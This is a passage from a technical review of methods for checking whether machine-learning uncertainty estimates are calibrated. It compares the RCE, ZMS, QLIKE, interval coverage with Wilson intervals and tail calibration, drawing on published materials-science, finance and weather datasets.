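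The bias grows with the variability of the mean squared error, so heavy tails make it worse. With a normal error on the foggy car, the RCE averages about 0.15 over many test sets. Pernot found the same effect in simulations that combined lighter and heavier tails for u and D. As the tails of the errors grew heavier, the average RCE rose clearly above 0, which makes calibrated models look too cautious. The ZMS had problems only when D had three degrees of freedom, the heaviest tail in that experiment.

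Pernot's remedy is to leave out the square roots:

(mean u² − mean E²) / mean u²

For a calibrated model, this averages exactly 0 for any given set of uncertainties. In his simulations, heavy tails still moved it away from 0, but in both directions, and the spread of results included 0.

Removing the square roots corrects the average but does not make the result steadier. For the foggy car, the new statistic is 0.90 with an error of 10 m and −2.73 with an error of 200 m, a wider range than before. It also has the same sign as the RCE, so the camera still appears to overstate its uncertainty in 68% of test sets.

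The verdict often stays the same as well. The new statistic equals 1 − (1 − RCE)², which rises whenever the RCE rises and is 0 when the RCE is 0. So a bootstrap interval formed by cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the resampled values includes 0 for the new statistic exactly when it includes 0 for the RCE.

### QLIKE and squared-error loss in finance

Financial forecasters face a similar choice. A bank may forecast the variance of tomorrow's return on a share, but it later observes only the return. If the expected return is close to zero, the squared return is a noisy but unbiased measurement of the true variance. The return plays the part of E and the forecast variance the part of u². Two common scores for such a forecast, where lower is better, are

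squared-error loss = (E² − u²)²

QLIKE = E²/u² + log u²

The first term of QLIKE (quasi-likelihood) is the squared z-score, so the average QLIKE over a test set is the ZMS plus the average of log u². The logarithm stops a forecaster from lowering the score by stating enormous variances. Many machine learning models that output uncertainties are trained to minimize an equivalent score, the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution. Pernot notes that for a fixed set of uncertainties, testing the value of that score is the same as testing the ZMS.

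*Volatility Forecasting Using Similarity-based Parameter Correction and Aggregated Shock Information* (2024) repeats an argument for QLIKE by Brownlees and colleagues that squared-error loss unfairly penalises forecasts made in turbulent markets. On a turbulent day, even a good forecast can miss by a large amount in absolute terms, as with the foggy car. *Deployment-Side Adaptiveness in Multi-Horizon Volatility Forecasting* (2026) points out that QLIKE also has a weakness. If the forecast variance is far too low, the ratio E²/u² becomes very large, as it did for the car with an uncertainty of 1 cm.

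Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, identified the scores that rank forecasts correctly when a noisy measurement stands in for the true variance. Patton proved that among these scores, only QLIKE depends solely on the ratio of the measurement to the forecast, and only squared-error loss depends solely on their difference.

Some analysts try to limit the influence of extreme returns by taking square roots before comparing, but this changes which forecast scores best. With squared returns as the measurement, the best-scoring forecast is only 0.64 times the true variance if returns are normal, and half the true variance if they follow a t distribution with ν = 4. More data do not remove this bias, because the root is taken for each day separately. The RCE takes its roots after averaging, so its bias shrinks as the test set grows when the variances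 are finite.

Patton also compared two forecasts of the variance of IBM's share returns over 2,500 trading days. One was a plain average over the previous 60 days, and the other, RiskMetrics, gave more weight to recent days. Of the five scores he tried, only QLIKE showed a significant difference, and it favoured RiskMetrics. Squared-error loss favoured the 60-day average, but not significantly. Neither forecast was optimal, and two valid scores can rank suboptimal forecasts differently.

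In *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts* (2007), Patton and Sheppard measured the power of such comparisons, meaning the chance that a test detects a real difference. They simulated returns with a known variance and tried six scores from the same family. QLIKE had the highest power in three of the four settings they plotted.

Another of their experiments is closer to a calibration check, because it tests one forecast instead of comparing two. The usual method fits a straight line, E² = α + βu², and tests whether α = 0 and β = 1. But E² is much noisier on days with a large variance, so those days have too much influence on the line. Patton and Sheppard divided the equation by u²:

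E²/u² = α/u² + β

If α is held at 0, the estimate of β is the ZMS. With 100 days of data and a nominal error rate of 5%, the usual test wrongly rejected a perfect forecast 23% of the time, and the divided version 11% of the time. With 1,000 days, the rates were 10% and 6%. The divided version also had about as much power as the usual test had with twice as many days of data.

### Where the parallel is inexact

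Unlike the variance comparison, squared-error loss squares the gap between E² and u² for each item, so it involves fourth powers of the errors. To compare two forecasts in the ordinary way under this loss, an analyst needs the variance of those fourth powers, and Patton and Sheppard note that this requires slightly more than eight finite moments. The variance comparison only averages the gaps, so four finite moments are enough for an ordinary standard error. Moving from squared-error loss to QLIKE may therefore bring a larger gain than moving from the RCE to the ZMS.

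QLIKE also has no fixed target. It ranks forecasts, whereas the ZMS tests whether one model's uncertainties have the right overall size. Suppose half the items have a true standard deviation of 1 and the other half 3. The ZMS is 1 both for a model that assigns √5 to every item and for one that assigns each item its correct value. The average QLIKE is 2.61 for the first model and 2.10 for the second, because QLIKE also rewards uncertainties that distinguish easy items from hard ones.

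Patton calls scores such as QLIKE "robust" because noise in the measured variance does not change how they rank forecasts, but he notes that such scores are generally not robust to outliers. The simulated returns in the power experiments were also normal once divided by their true standard deviation, the case where z-scores behave best. Patton and Sheppard acknowledge that this is close to ideal. They expect the fat tails of real returns to make squared-error loss perform even worse, but QLIKE also suffers if those tails remain after the division.

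Real forecast comparisons have very heavy tails. In *Forecast Comparison Tests Under Fat-Tails*, Yamashita (2021) examined score differences between competing variance forecasts from two published studies and found that the estimated tail exponents were mostly below 2, which implies infinite variance. Yamashita's thesis, *Three Essays on Financial Risk Management and Fat Tails* (2020), reports that infinite variance is especially likely with squared-error loss.

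Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026) showed in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* that when the differences in score have infinite variance, a standard test with a nominal error rate of 5% can find a difference between two equally good forecasts up to 70% of the time, and more data do not help. They recommend subsampling, which sets the threshold for significance using the results on many shorter stretches of the data. In their study of risk forecasts for emerging-market currencies, one sophisticated model was significantly better than all nine of its competitors under the standard test. With subsampling, simple forecasts based on a rolling window of past data were not significantly worse than any of the sophisticated ones.

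## How often do the two checks disagree on real data?

Simulations don't show how often heavy tails affect calibration checks in practice, so Pernot collected nine published sets of errors and stated uncertainties from chemistry and materials science, with 2,040 to 13,885 items each. The original researchers had already recalibrated the uncertainties, adjusting them to better match observed errors. The sets are less varied than they look because six come from two collections of materials, one on diffusion (how atoms move through a solid) and one on perovskites (a family of crystals), each with three kinds of model. Set 7 contains the molecular energies discussed earlier, and Sets 8 and 9 concern how a compound divides between oil and water.

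### How heavy the tails are

Pernot fitted an inverse-gamma distribution to the squared uncertainties in each set. He fitted an F distribution, which is the distribution of a squared Student's t variable, to the squared errors and squared z-scores. For each fit, he chose the parameters that minimized the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the model.

The fitted shape parameter for u² ranged from 0.8 to 31. It was below 2 in five of the nine sets, which implies that u² has infinite variance in those sets. The fitted ν ranged from 0.8 to 10 for the errors and from 0.9 to 20 for the z-scores. Dividing the errors by their stated uncertainties made the tails lighter in seven sets and slightly heavier in Sets 5 and 8. The z-scores in four sets still had a fitted ν below 4, where the ZMS has no finite standard error. The fits for u² are rough in Sets 1, 2 and 6 because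 the uncertainties in those sets have two peaks and the fitted curve has only one.

### Five disagreements in nine sets

The table gives the results of both checks with 95% bootstrap intervals. The last two columns show the factor by which all the stated uncertainties would have to be multiplied to bring each check to its target value. This factor is 1 − RCE for the variance comparison and √ZMS for the z-scores.

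| Set | Data and model | RCE (target 0) | ZMS (target 1) | Factor from RCE | Factor from ZMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diffusion, random forest | 0.019 (−0.021 to 0.055), pass | 0.96 (0.87 to 1.11), pass | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | Perovskites, random forest | −0.039 (−0.106 to 0.020), pass | 0.89 (0.80 to 0.999), fail | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| 3 | Diffusion, linear model | −0.008 (−0.054 to 0.040), pass | 1.12 (1.05 to 1.20), fail | 1.01 | 1.06 |
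| 4 | Perovskites, linear model | 0.055 (−0.0025 to 0.12), pass | 1.23 (1.16 to 1.30), fail | 0.95 | 1.11 |
| 5 | Diffusion, Gaussian process | 0.099 (0.057 to 0.14), fail | 0.85 (0.78 to 0.93), fail | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 6 | Perovskites, Gaussian process | 0.092 (0.0008 to 0.16), fail | 0.98 (0.85 to 1.15), pass | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 7 | Molecular energies, neural networks | −0.26 (−0.68 to −0.0012), fail | 0.97 (0.94 to 1.01), pass | 1.26 | 0.98 |
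| 8 | Oil and water, "10k" version | 0.046 (0.008 to 0.077), fail | 0.93 (0.87 to 0.99), fail | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 9 | Oil and water, "150k" version | −0.013 (−0.072 to 0.027), pass | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.08), pass | 1.01 | 0.98 |

The two checks disagree on Sets 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. The ZMS of Set 2 and the RCE of Sets 6 and 7 fail because one end of the interval misses the target by about 0.001. Those ends are estimated from 10,000 random resamples and have a random error of roughly 0.001 to 0.004, so a second run with new random numbers could reverse all three verdicts. The checks would then disagree on only two sets.

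The factors are a firmer basis for comparison than the verdicts. The two factors differ by less than 0.03 in the four sets where the verdicts match, and by 0.05 to 0.28 in the other five. The checks therefore describe those five sets differently, regardless of which side of the threshold each result falls on.

In Set 4, the RCE of 0.055 implies that the uncertainties are about 6% too large, while the ZMS of 1.23 implies that they should be 11% larger. Both can be true of the same data because (1 − RCE)² is an average of the squared z-scores weighted by u². For Set 4, this weighted average is 0.89 and the plain average is 1.23, so the squared z-scores must be smaller where the stated uncertainty is large. Most likely, the model understates its uncertainty on many ordinary items and overstates it on the items with the largest stated uncertainties. These two faults nearly cancel in the variance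 comparison, so that check passes. The z-scores in this set have fairly light tails (a fitted ν of about 8), so there is little reason to doubt the ZMS failure.

Set 7 is the reverse case. The RCE of −0.26 implies that the uncertainties should be 26% larger, but its interval runs from no change to an increase of 68%. The ZMS, computed from the same molecules, has a much narrower interval. A few molecules with very large uncertainties could explain the difference, and Pernot tested this directly.

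### Removing the largest uncertainties

He removed the items with the largest stated uncertainties from each set in steps, up to 10% of the set, and recalculated both checks after each step. This is fairer than removing the largest errors. If the error model holds, the errors have the right variance at every level of u, so any group of items chosen by u alone should still have an RCE of 0 and a ZMS of 1.

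The ZMS never moved more than the RCE, and it stayed within its original interval in all nine sets. The RCE moved outside its interval in Sets 3, 4 and 7. In Sets 2 and 6 the RCE stayed inside its interval but moved more than the ZMS. The checks disagree on these same five sets. In four of them the RCE changed quickly while the first 1% to 4% of items were removed and then settled, which suggests that a few outlying uncertainties were responsible. In Set 4 it changed smoothly, as it would if the whole upper tail were responsible.

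Removing the 5% of items with the largest uncertainties made the two checks agree much better for Sets 3, 4 and 7. Pernot concludes that the largest uncertainties can make the RCE unreliable. The experiment shows that the RCE depends heavily on those items, but not that its result is wrong. The model may misjudge its uncertainty on them, which would barely change the ZMS. If the squared z-scores of the 139 molecules in Set 7 with the largest uncertainties (the top 1%) averaged 3 instead of 1, the ZMS would rise by only 0.02. An evaluator who cares about the hardest cases would have to examine those molecules separately.

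Sets 2 and 6 do not fit this explanation. After the same 5% cut, the RCE result for Set 2 was further from its target than before, and the result for Set 6 barely changed. The problem in both sets is extremely heavy-tailed errors, and dividing them by the stated uncertainty does not remove enough of the tail. The fitted ν for the z-scores in Set 6 is 0.85. A ν below 2 would make the true ZMS infinite, so the observed ZMS of 0.98 is close to 1 by accident. Pernot draws no conclusion about the calibration of either set.

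### The β_GM screen

The screen described in the previous section, β_GM, divides the gap between mean and median by the average distance from the median. Pernot uses it because it needs no fitted distribution and remains meaningful when the variance is infinite. He calls it robust, but although it is bounded, it is still sensitive to outliers. As one value grows without limit, that value dominates both the numerator and the denominator, and β_GM approaches 1. This sensitivity is useful in a screen because one such value is enough to make an average of squares unreliable.

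Sets 2, 3, 4 and 7 exceed Pernot's limit of 0.6 for u². The two checks disagree on all four of these sets and on only one other, Set 6, which has a value of 0.50. For the squared z-scores, only Sets 2 and 6 exceed the limit of 0.8. These indicative limits work well here, but Pernot derived them from simulations that he had designed to resemble the same nine sets.

The β_GM limit of 0.8 also looks lenient for z-scores. In the simulations, the bootstrap intervals began to fail when the z-scores had fewer than six degrees of freedom (ν). Pernot took the limit from the errors at that point, which had heavier tails than the z-scores. For squared t values, β_GM is only about 0.73 at ν = 6 and 0.79 at ν = 4. Sets 5, 7 and 8 have β_GM values of 0.78 or 0.79 and a fitted ν below 4, so they pass the screen although their intervals may be too narrow. Set 7 would still pass the calibration check, because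 a wider interval would also contain 1. The failure of Set 8 is less certain, because its ZMS interval ends at 0.99.

### Thirty-three more sets

Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024) provide a larger collection in *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance*. They trained random forests to predict 33 properties, from concrete strength to the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and the spread of those predictions, after recalibration, is the stated uncertainty.

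The two checks agreed on only 14 of the 33 sets when Pernot ran them on the published errors and uncertainties. A follow-up paper, *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2024), counts 16 sets, about half the collection, whose squared z-scores reach the limit of 0.8. Pernot could test six of those 16 by counting how many true values fall inside the stated intervals. The variance comparison is affected more often, because the squared errors exceed 0.8 in 27 sets. That leaves six sets with no warning from either the errors or the uncertainties.

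Heavy tails should not be the main problem in those six sets, yet the two checks disagree in all of them. The RCE is negative, which implies that the uncertainties are too small, while the ZMS is below 1, which implies that they are too large. Some of the gaps are tiny, but others are not. For the diffusion data, the RCE is −0.08 and the ZMS is 0.87, which correspond to factors of 1.08 and 0.93. Heavy tails therefore cannot be the only cause of the disagreements. A model whose calibration changes with the size of its stated uncertainty will also produce them, which is probably what happens in Set 4.

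The number of items overstates how much evidence these sets hold. Jacobs and colleagues used repeated cross-validation. They divided the materials into five parts, predicted each part with a model trained on the other four, and repeated this with new divisions, for 25 splits in all. Each material supplies about five errors, so the elastic tensor set, which concerns how strongly materials resist compression, has 5,905 items but only 1,181 materials. A bootstrap that treats all 5,905 items as independent gives intervals that are too narrow, by a factor of up to √5 (about 2.2) if the five errors for a material are nearly identical.

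The same problem probably affects the original nine sets. Each of the three diffusion sets has 2,040 items, exactly five times the 408 materials in the diffusion data of Jacobs and colleagues. If Set 3's ZMS interval were 2.2 times as wide, it would start at about 0.96 and the set would pass both checks.

### How a ZMS of 820 passed

As mentioned earlier, Pernot found five outlying errors in the elastic tensor set and a ZMS of 820 that still passed. The RCE is only 0.09, so the squared errors as a whole are unremarkable, and the stated uncertainties for those five items must be far smaller than usual.

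If one item supplied nearly all of the ZMS, the 37% of resamples that omit it would give a value near 1, and the interval would easily include 1. If all five outliers contributed equally, only about 0.7% of resamples would omit them all, too few to bring the lower end of a 95% interval down to 1. The pass therefore suggests that one or two items, or three at most, dominate the total. Each material appears about five times, so all five outliers may be the same material.

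An evaluator who recorded only the verdict would list this model as calibrated. Jacobs and colleagues name the elastic tensor data among the sets whose z-scores recalibration "dramatically corrected", but a ZMS of 820 means that the z-scores in the published files still have a standard deviation of about 29 instead of 1. For the metallic glass data, the ZMS was still about 10²⁶ after Pernot removed 2,213 uncertainties that were zero or negative. He treats this value as a numerical artefact.

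### Must calibrated z-scores be normal?

Jacobs and colleagues say z-scores should ideally follow a standard normal distribution, and they measure miscalibration by the area between the cumulative curve of the z-scores and the normal curve. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) evaluates a random forest in the same way. In his follow-up, Pernot found that Student's t distributions describe the z-scores well in 31 of the 33 sets, with fitted ν ranging from very low values to above 1,000, where the t distribution is practically normal.

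The standard for judging a model's calibration should depend on what the model predicts. If it outputs only a standard deviation, the z-scores can have a distribution of any shape, as in the error model above. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026), a statistics paper about correcting approximate calculations, likewise requires only a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the model predicts a full normal distribution, the shape is part of the prediction and can fairly be tested. *A deep learning approach to member identification and mass estimation* (2026), which estimates the masses of galaxy clusters, says that the z-scores of a well-calibrated normal prediction should also be symmetric and have normal tails. Several of its models don't meet this requirement, which the paper attributes to the normal approximation.

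The difference matters for heavy-tailed data. If z-scores follow a t distribution with ν = 3, scaled to have variance 1, about 82% of them lie between −1 and 1, compared with 68% for a normal distribution. A test of normality would therefore reject them.

In practice the two sides aim at nearly the same target. Jacobs and colleagues recalibrate by minimising the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution. Suppose this means multiplying every uncertainty by a factor s. The part of the score that depends on s is then proportional to

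ZMS/s² + log s²

where ZMS is the value before the adjustment. This is smallest when s² = ZMS, and after that adjustment the ZMS is exactly 1 on the data used for the fit. Multiplying all the uncertainties by one number cannot change the shape of the z-scores, so a procedure with a normal distribution built into it ends up enforcing the variance condition and leaves the tails as they were.

### Evidence from other groups

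One author made all the above comparisons of the RCE and the ZMS, using data from one scientific field. Later publications mostly cite the findings without replicating them. The review *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) calls Pernot's work on calibration within groups insightful. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of medical pulse signals, accepts his finding that outliers distort the ENCE.

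*Equivariant Covariance Tensors* (2026) gives some independent support to the premise that heavy tails are common, describing heavy-tailed errors as usual in materials data. Its model, trained with a score that penalises extreme errors less than the normal likelihood does, had lower calibration error and better accuracy on a standard materials database.

The benchmark by Wibbeke and colleagues comes closest to an outside test. It did not include the RCE or the ZMS on the whole test set, but it did include two related measures, the ENCE and the normal log-likelihood. When Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to 16 real datasets, at least one measure improved and another got worse in nearly every case. The measures also conflicted on ten synthetic datasets without noise, so they attribute the conflicts to the measures themselves.

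They recommend the ENCE, which Pernot expects to suffer from heavy-tailed errors just as the RCE does. Their evidence does not settle whether it does, because they drew all the errors in their tests from normal distributions. To see which measures detect a fault, they created perfectly calibrated predictions and then spoiled them, for example by multiplying every uncertainty by 0.9. They had to use artificial data because nobody can observe the true uncertainty of a real prediction. For the same reason, when the RCE and the ZMS disagree on real data, we cannot tell from the disagreement alone which of them is misleading.

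## Is counting how often intervals contain the truth a safer check?

Both checks described so far average squared values, so one extreme item can determine the result. An evaluator can avoid this by checking only whether each true value lies inside a stated interval. If a camera gives a 95% interval of 36 to 44 m for the distance to a car, a true distance of 43 m is a hit and 45 m is a miss. Coverage is the share of hits in the test set, which should be 95% here. Researchers often call it the prediction interval coverage probability (PICP).

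One item can change coverage by at most 1/n, where n is the number of items. In the earlier example with 1,000 cars, a single z-score of 100 raised the ZMS from 1 to 11 but lowered coverage by only 0.1 percentage points. The five outlying errors behind the ZMS of 820 in the elastic tensor set could lower coverage by at most 0.08 percentage points.

If the items are independent and each has the same probability p of being a hit, the number of hits among n items follows a binomial distribution. The standard error of the coverage is then √(p(1 − p)/n), however heavy the tails of the errors are. For 1,000 items and a true coverage of 95%, it is 0.7 percentage points.

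### The Wilson interval

The textbook 95% confidence interval for a share is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share. It works badly near 0 and 1, which is a problem for a check with a target of 95%. If all 100 items are hits, the interval has zero width, implying that the true coverage is exactly 100%.

The Wilson interval avoids this by using the standard error that each possible true coverage p would imply. It contains every p for which

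|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards agency, gives the two limits that come from solving this for p:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With 940 hits in 1,000 items, the interval runs from 92.4% to 95.3%, which includes 95%, so the model passes. With 100 hits in 100 items, the interval runs from 96.3% to 100%, which excludes 95%. The model fails because its own intervals are too wide.

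*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared such methods on simulated right-or-wrong test results for language models. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short, while Wilson intervals came close to the nominal rate. Pernot uses a slightly wider version of the Wilson interval, which corrects for hits being whole numbers.

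All these intervals assume independent items. Bowyer and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when several questions concern the same passage of text, because a hard passage makes a model miss several of them together. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* adapts the Wilson interval to such data by replacing n with an effective sample size. The repeated predictions for each material in the elastic tensor set need the same correction.

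### From a standard deviation to an interval

When a model outputs intervals, coverage tests them directly. But many models output only a standard deviation u, and the share of errors within a given multiple of u depends on the shape of the z-score distribution. Because errors in chemistry are often not normal, *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (Pernot, 2022) advised against testing such models by coverage.

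In the August 2024 follow-up, Pernot found that this objection largely doesn't apply to the interval ±1.96u. If z-scores follow a Student's t distribution with variance 1, this interval contains close to 95% of the errors for almost any ν above 3. The table shows the share of errors inside this interval and two others.

| Distribution of z-scores (variance 1) | Within ±1u | Within ±1.96u | Within ±3u |
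|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 68.3% | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| Student's t, ν = 10 | 71.0% | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| Student's t, ν = 5 | 74.7% | 94.7% | 98.8% |
| Student's t, ν = 4 | 77.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| Student's t, ν = 3 | 81.8% | 95.7% | 98.6% |

This happens because all these distributions have the same variance. In a heavy-tailed one, a few extreme values account for much of the variance, so most of the others must lie closer to zero. Compared with a normal distribution, more values lie near the centre and far out, and fewer lie in between. Within about two standard deviations, the extra values near the centre nearly offset the missing ones further out, so intervals of that width miss about as often as they would under a normal distribution. The two do not cancel at one standard deviation, and at three the share of misses rises from 0.3% to over 1%.

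According to Pernot, the deviation from 95% is at most half a percentage point for ν above 3. It is slightly larger at ν = 3 and grows quickly below that. At ν = 2.1, the interval contains about 99% of a perfectly calibrated model's errors.

This holds for the t distribution, but not for calibrated errors in general. The model described earlier, whose errors are always +u or −u, is perfectly calibrated but would fail the check because its coverage is 100%. If the z-scores followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and moderately heavy tails, coverage would be 93.7%. For any distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 74% coverage. Pernot's case for the shortcut therefore depends on his finding that t distributions fit the z-scores well in 31 of the 33 materials sets.

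### Coverage in the 33 materials sets

Pernot accepts a model if the Wilson interval for its coverage overlaps the range from 94.5% to 95.5%. The half-point margin on each side allows for the small deviations in the table. Without this margin, those deviations would cause failures on large test sets. With 10,000 items and ν = 5, for instance, a test against exactly 95% would reject about a fifth of perfectly calibrated models.

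He again used the β_GM screen to choose which sets to test. In simulations with 10,000 items, coverage left the accepted range mainly when ν was 3 or less, which corresponds to a β_GM of about 0.85 for the squared z-scores. Because this limit is higher than the ZMS limit of 0.8, 23 of the 33 sets could be tested by coverage, compared with 17 by the ZMS.

Of the 23 sets, 18 passed. The other five had coverage slightly above the target, at most 97%, so their intervals were somewhat too wide. The verdicts agreed for 13 of the 17 sets that both methods could test. Of the other four, two passed on coverage and failed on the ZMS, and two did the reverse. The Wilson intervals are probably too narrow because of the repeated predictions, so the five failures are less certain than they look and the 18 passes are weaker evidence.

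Neither method could test the remaining ten sets. A binomial interval for their coverage would still be valid if the items were independent, but the evaluator would not know what coverage to compare it with, because ±1.96u need not contain 95% of the errors when the tails are so heavy. If the models had stated 95% intervals instead of standard deviations, the evaluator could have used coverage to test all 33 sets.

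At one standard deviation, coverage was too high in every set against Pernot's target of 67%, which is slightly below the 68.3% expected for a normal distribution. Heavy-tailed z-scores produce this result even when the standard deviations are correct, so it is not evidence that the uncertainties are too large.

### How many items each check needs

Counting hits discards information, because it ignores where inside or outside the interval an error lies. Suppose a model states all its uncertainties 10% too small, and an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a test that has a 5% false alarm rate. The approximate number of items needed is

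n = ((1.96 × s₀ + 0.84 × s₁) / d)²

Here d is the statistic's distance from its target. The standard deviation of one item's contribution is s₀ for a calibrated model and s₁ for the faulty one.

For the ZMS, each item contributes Z². Every z-score is 1/0.9 times its correct size, so the true ZMS is 1.235 and d is 0.235. With normal z-scores, s₀ is 1.41 and s₁ is 1.75, which gives about 330 items. For coverage, each item contributes 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The true coverage falls to 92.2%, so d is 0.028, s₀ is 0.218 and s₁ is 0.268, which gives about 550 items.

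| Distribution of z-scores before the fault | ZMS | Coverage, target exactly 95% | Coverage, target 94.5% to 95.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 330 | 550 | 870 |
| Student's t, ν = 5 | 1,300 | 880 | 1,600 |
| Student's t, ν = 4 | no finite number | 1,400 | 2,900 |

Coverage thus needs about two-thirds more items than the ZMS when z-scores are normal, and about a third fewer when ν = 5. Pernot's tolerance increases the number of items coverage needs (last column), enough that the ZMS again needs fewer at ν = 5. That advantage is partly theoretical because the formula treats the standard error of the ZMS as known. A real evaluator has to estimate it from the data, and Pernot's bootstrap intervals were already unreliable at ν = 5. At ν = 4 the formula gives no number for the ZMS because Z² has infinite variance.

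Coverage also becomes unreliable when the tails are heavy enough. At ν = 3, a calibrated model's intervals contain 95.7% of true values, and those of a model that understates its uncertainty by 10% contain 94.5%. Both figures are so close to the accepted range that no realistic test set could tell them apart.

Larger faults are easier to find. Pernot calculated in 2022 that about 200 items can distinguish a coverage of 90% from a target of 95% with 80% power. With normal z-scores, a coverage of 90% means that the uncertainties are about 16% too small. Detecting a difference of one percentage point takes more than 2,000 items. Excess coverage is easier to detect than a shortfall of the same size, because the standard error of the coverage shrinks as the true coverage approaches 100%. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) gives 150 items for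 distinguishing 99% from 95%, whereas the formula above gives about 280 for distinguishing 91% from 95%.

### What coverage hides

Suppose two models each have 50 misses on 1,000 test items, so both have a coverage of exactly 95%. The first model's misses all have a z-score of 2, just outside the interval, while the second model's all have a z-score of 20. The misses add 0.2 to the first model's ZMS and 20 to the second's. Coverage is stable because it doesn't depend on the size of a miss, but this also means it cannot distinguish a harmless miss from a disastrous one, and the runway network's 184 m error would count as just one miss.

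Coverage also doesn't measure whether the intervals are useful. Suppose a camera's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 m for the easy half of the cars in a test set and 3 m for the hard half. If the camera's interval is ±4.93 m for every car, its coverage is 95%. But the interval covers practically all the easy cars, for which it is far too wide, and only 90% of the hard ones. Finding this fault requires measuring coverage separately for each group.

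When intervals are much too wide, coverage is close to 100% regardless of by how much. With normal errors, doubling the correct uncertainties gives a coverage of 99.99%, and multiplying them by ten gives practically 100%. The ZMS still distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.25 in the first and 0.01 in the second.

Pernot suggested measuring the size of such a mismatch by dividing the average width of the stated intervals by the width of the range that contains the central 95% of the errors. He treats a ratio of 1 as the target, which is correct only if the uncertainties are all similar. For the easy and hard cars, correct intervals are ±1.96 m and ±5.88 m, or ±3.92 m on average, while the central 95% of all the errors lie within ±4.93 m. The ratio is therefore 0.79, even though every interval is correct. Comparing the central 95% range of the z-scores with ±1.96 would avoid this problem.

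### Full distributions and probability integral transforms

A model can also output a full probability distribution for each true value, which gives a probability for every possible interval and can describe heavy tails explicitly. If the distribution is normal, an error of more than five standard deviations should occur about once in 1.7 million items. If it is a Student's t distribution with ν = 3 and the same standard deviation, such an error should occur about once in 310.

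The usual check on full distributions is the probability integral transform, or PIT. For each item, the evaluator calculates F(y), the probability that the stated distribution F gives to values no larger than the true value y. If a camera gives a 25% chance that a car is no more than 38 m away, and the car is 38 m away, the PIT is 0.25. When the stated distributions are right, the true value lies below the 10% point in 10% of cases, below the 20% point in 20%, and so on, so the PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The central 95% interval contains the true value when the PIT is between 0.025 and 0.975. An even spread therefore means that central intervals have correct coverage at every level.

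*Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows why checking coverage at a single level can mislead. Their neural network predicts a Student's t distribution for each force on an atom, with degrees of freedom that vary from atom to atom. They compared it with a group of five networks that predicts a normal distribution. On data for liquid water, the group's nominal 95% regions contained only 25.5% of the true forces. After they adjusted the group on separate data to have the right coverage at the 90% level, its coverage at the 95% level was 93.1%, compared with 91.0% for the single network. But the single network had a smaller average gap between stated and observed coverage over many levels, 0.114 compared with 0.256 for the adjusted group.

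An even spread of PITs still shows only average calibration, so opposite faults can cancel out. It is also a poor test for extreme errors. For a stated normal distribution, errors of +10 and +100 standard deviations both give a PIT of almost exactly 1, and a few such errors hardly change the overall spread.

### Tail calibration

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, developed a check that looks only at values above a high threshold t. It asks whether such values occur as often as the forecasts imply, and whether they exceed the threshold by as much as the forecasts imply. For an item whose true value y is above t, the excess PIT is

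(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

This is the fraction of the stated probability above t that lies between t and y. A forecaster is tail calibrated if, for every number v between 0 and 1,

P(true value > t and excess PIT ≤ v) / mean of (1 − F(t)) → v

as t approaches the largest possible value. Setting v = 1 gives the condition on frequency, that the share of values above t must match the average stated probability of exceeding it. Given that, the rest of the definition requires the excess PITs to be evenly spread. Both conditions are necessary. A forecaster who states every probability above the threshold ten times too low can still have evenly spread excess PITs, because the factor of ten cancels in the formula.

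The same check works for large errors if the absolute error replaces the true value. Suppose a camera outputs a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m for each of 5,000 cars, but its errors follow a t distribution with ν = 5 and the same standard deviation. The true ZMS is 1 and the true coverage of ±1.96u is 94.7%, so the camera would usually pass both checks. The normal distributions imply 13 or 14 errors above 3 m, but about 59 will occur. They also imply that only 2% of errors above 3 m will exceed 4 m, but about 30% will. If the camera had output only a standard deviation, this would not be a calibration fault, but anyone who assumed normal errors would badly underestimate the danger.

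Allen and colleagues applied their method to 81,548 one-day forecasts of rain and snow at 112 stations in central Europe. They corrected a weather model's output once with a logistic distribution and once with a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail. The logistic forecasts were about 1% more accurate by a standard score, and most forecasters would have accepted them based on the usual PIT check. But their tails were clearly too light above thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm. Allen and colleagues judged the extreme value forecasts to be calibrated overall and in the tail.

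Their formal tests support the second judgement less firmly. For the extreme value forecasts, the test of an even spread gave p-values of 0.00 at 5 mm, 0.01 at 10 mm and 0.83 at 15 mm, where a small value is evidence against calibration. The test of frequency gave 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 at the same thresholds. The 0.83 at 15 mm is based on only about 400 cases, compared with about 2,400 at 5 mm, so that test was less likely to detect a fault. However, the tests assume independent cases, and one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations, which makes the p-values too small.

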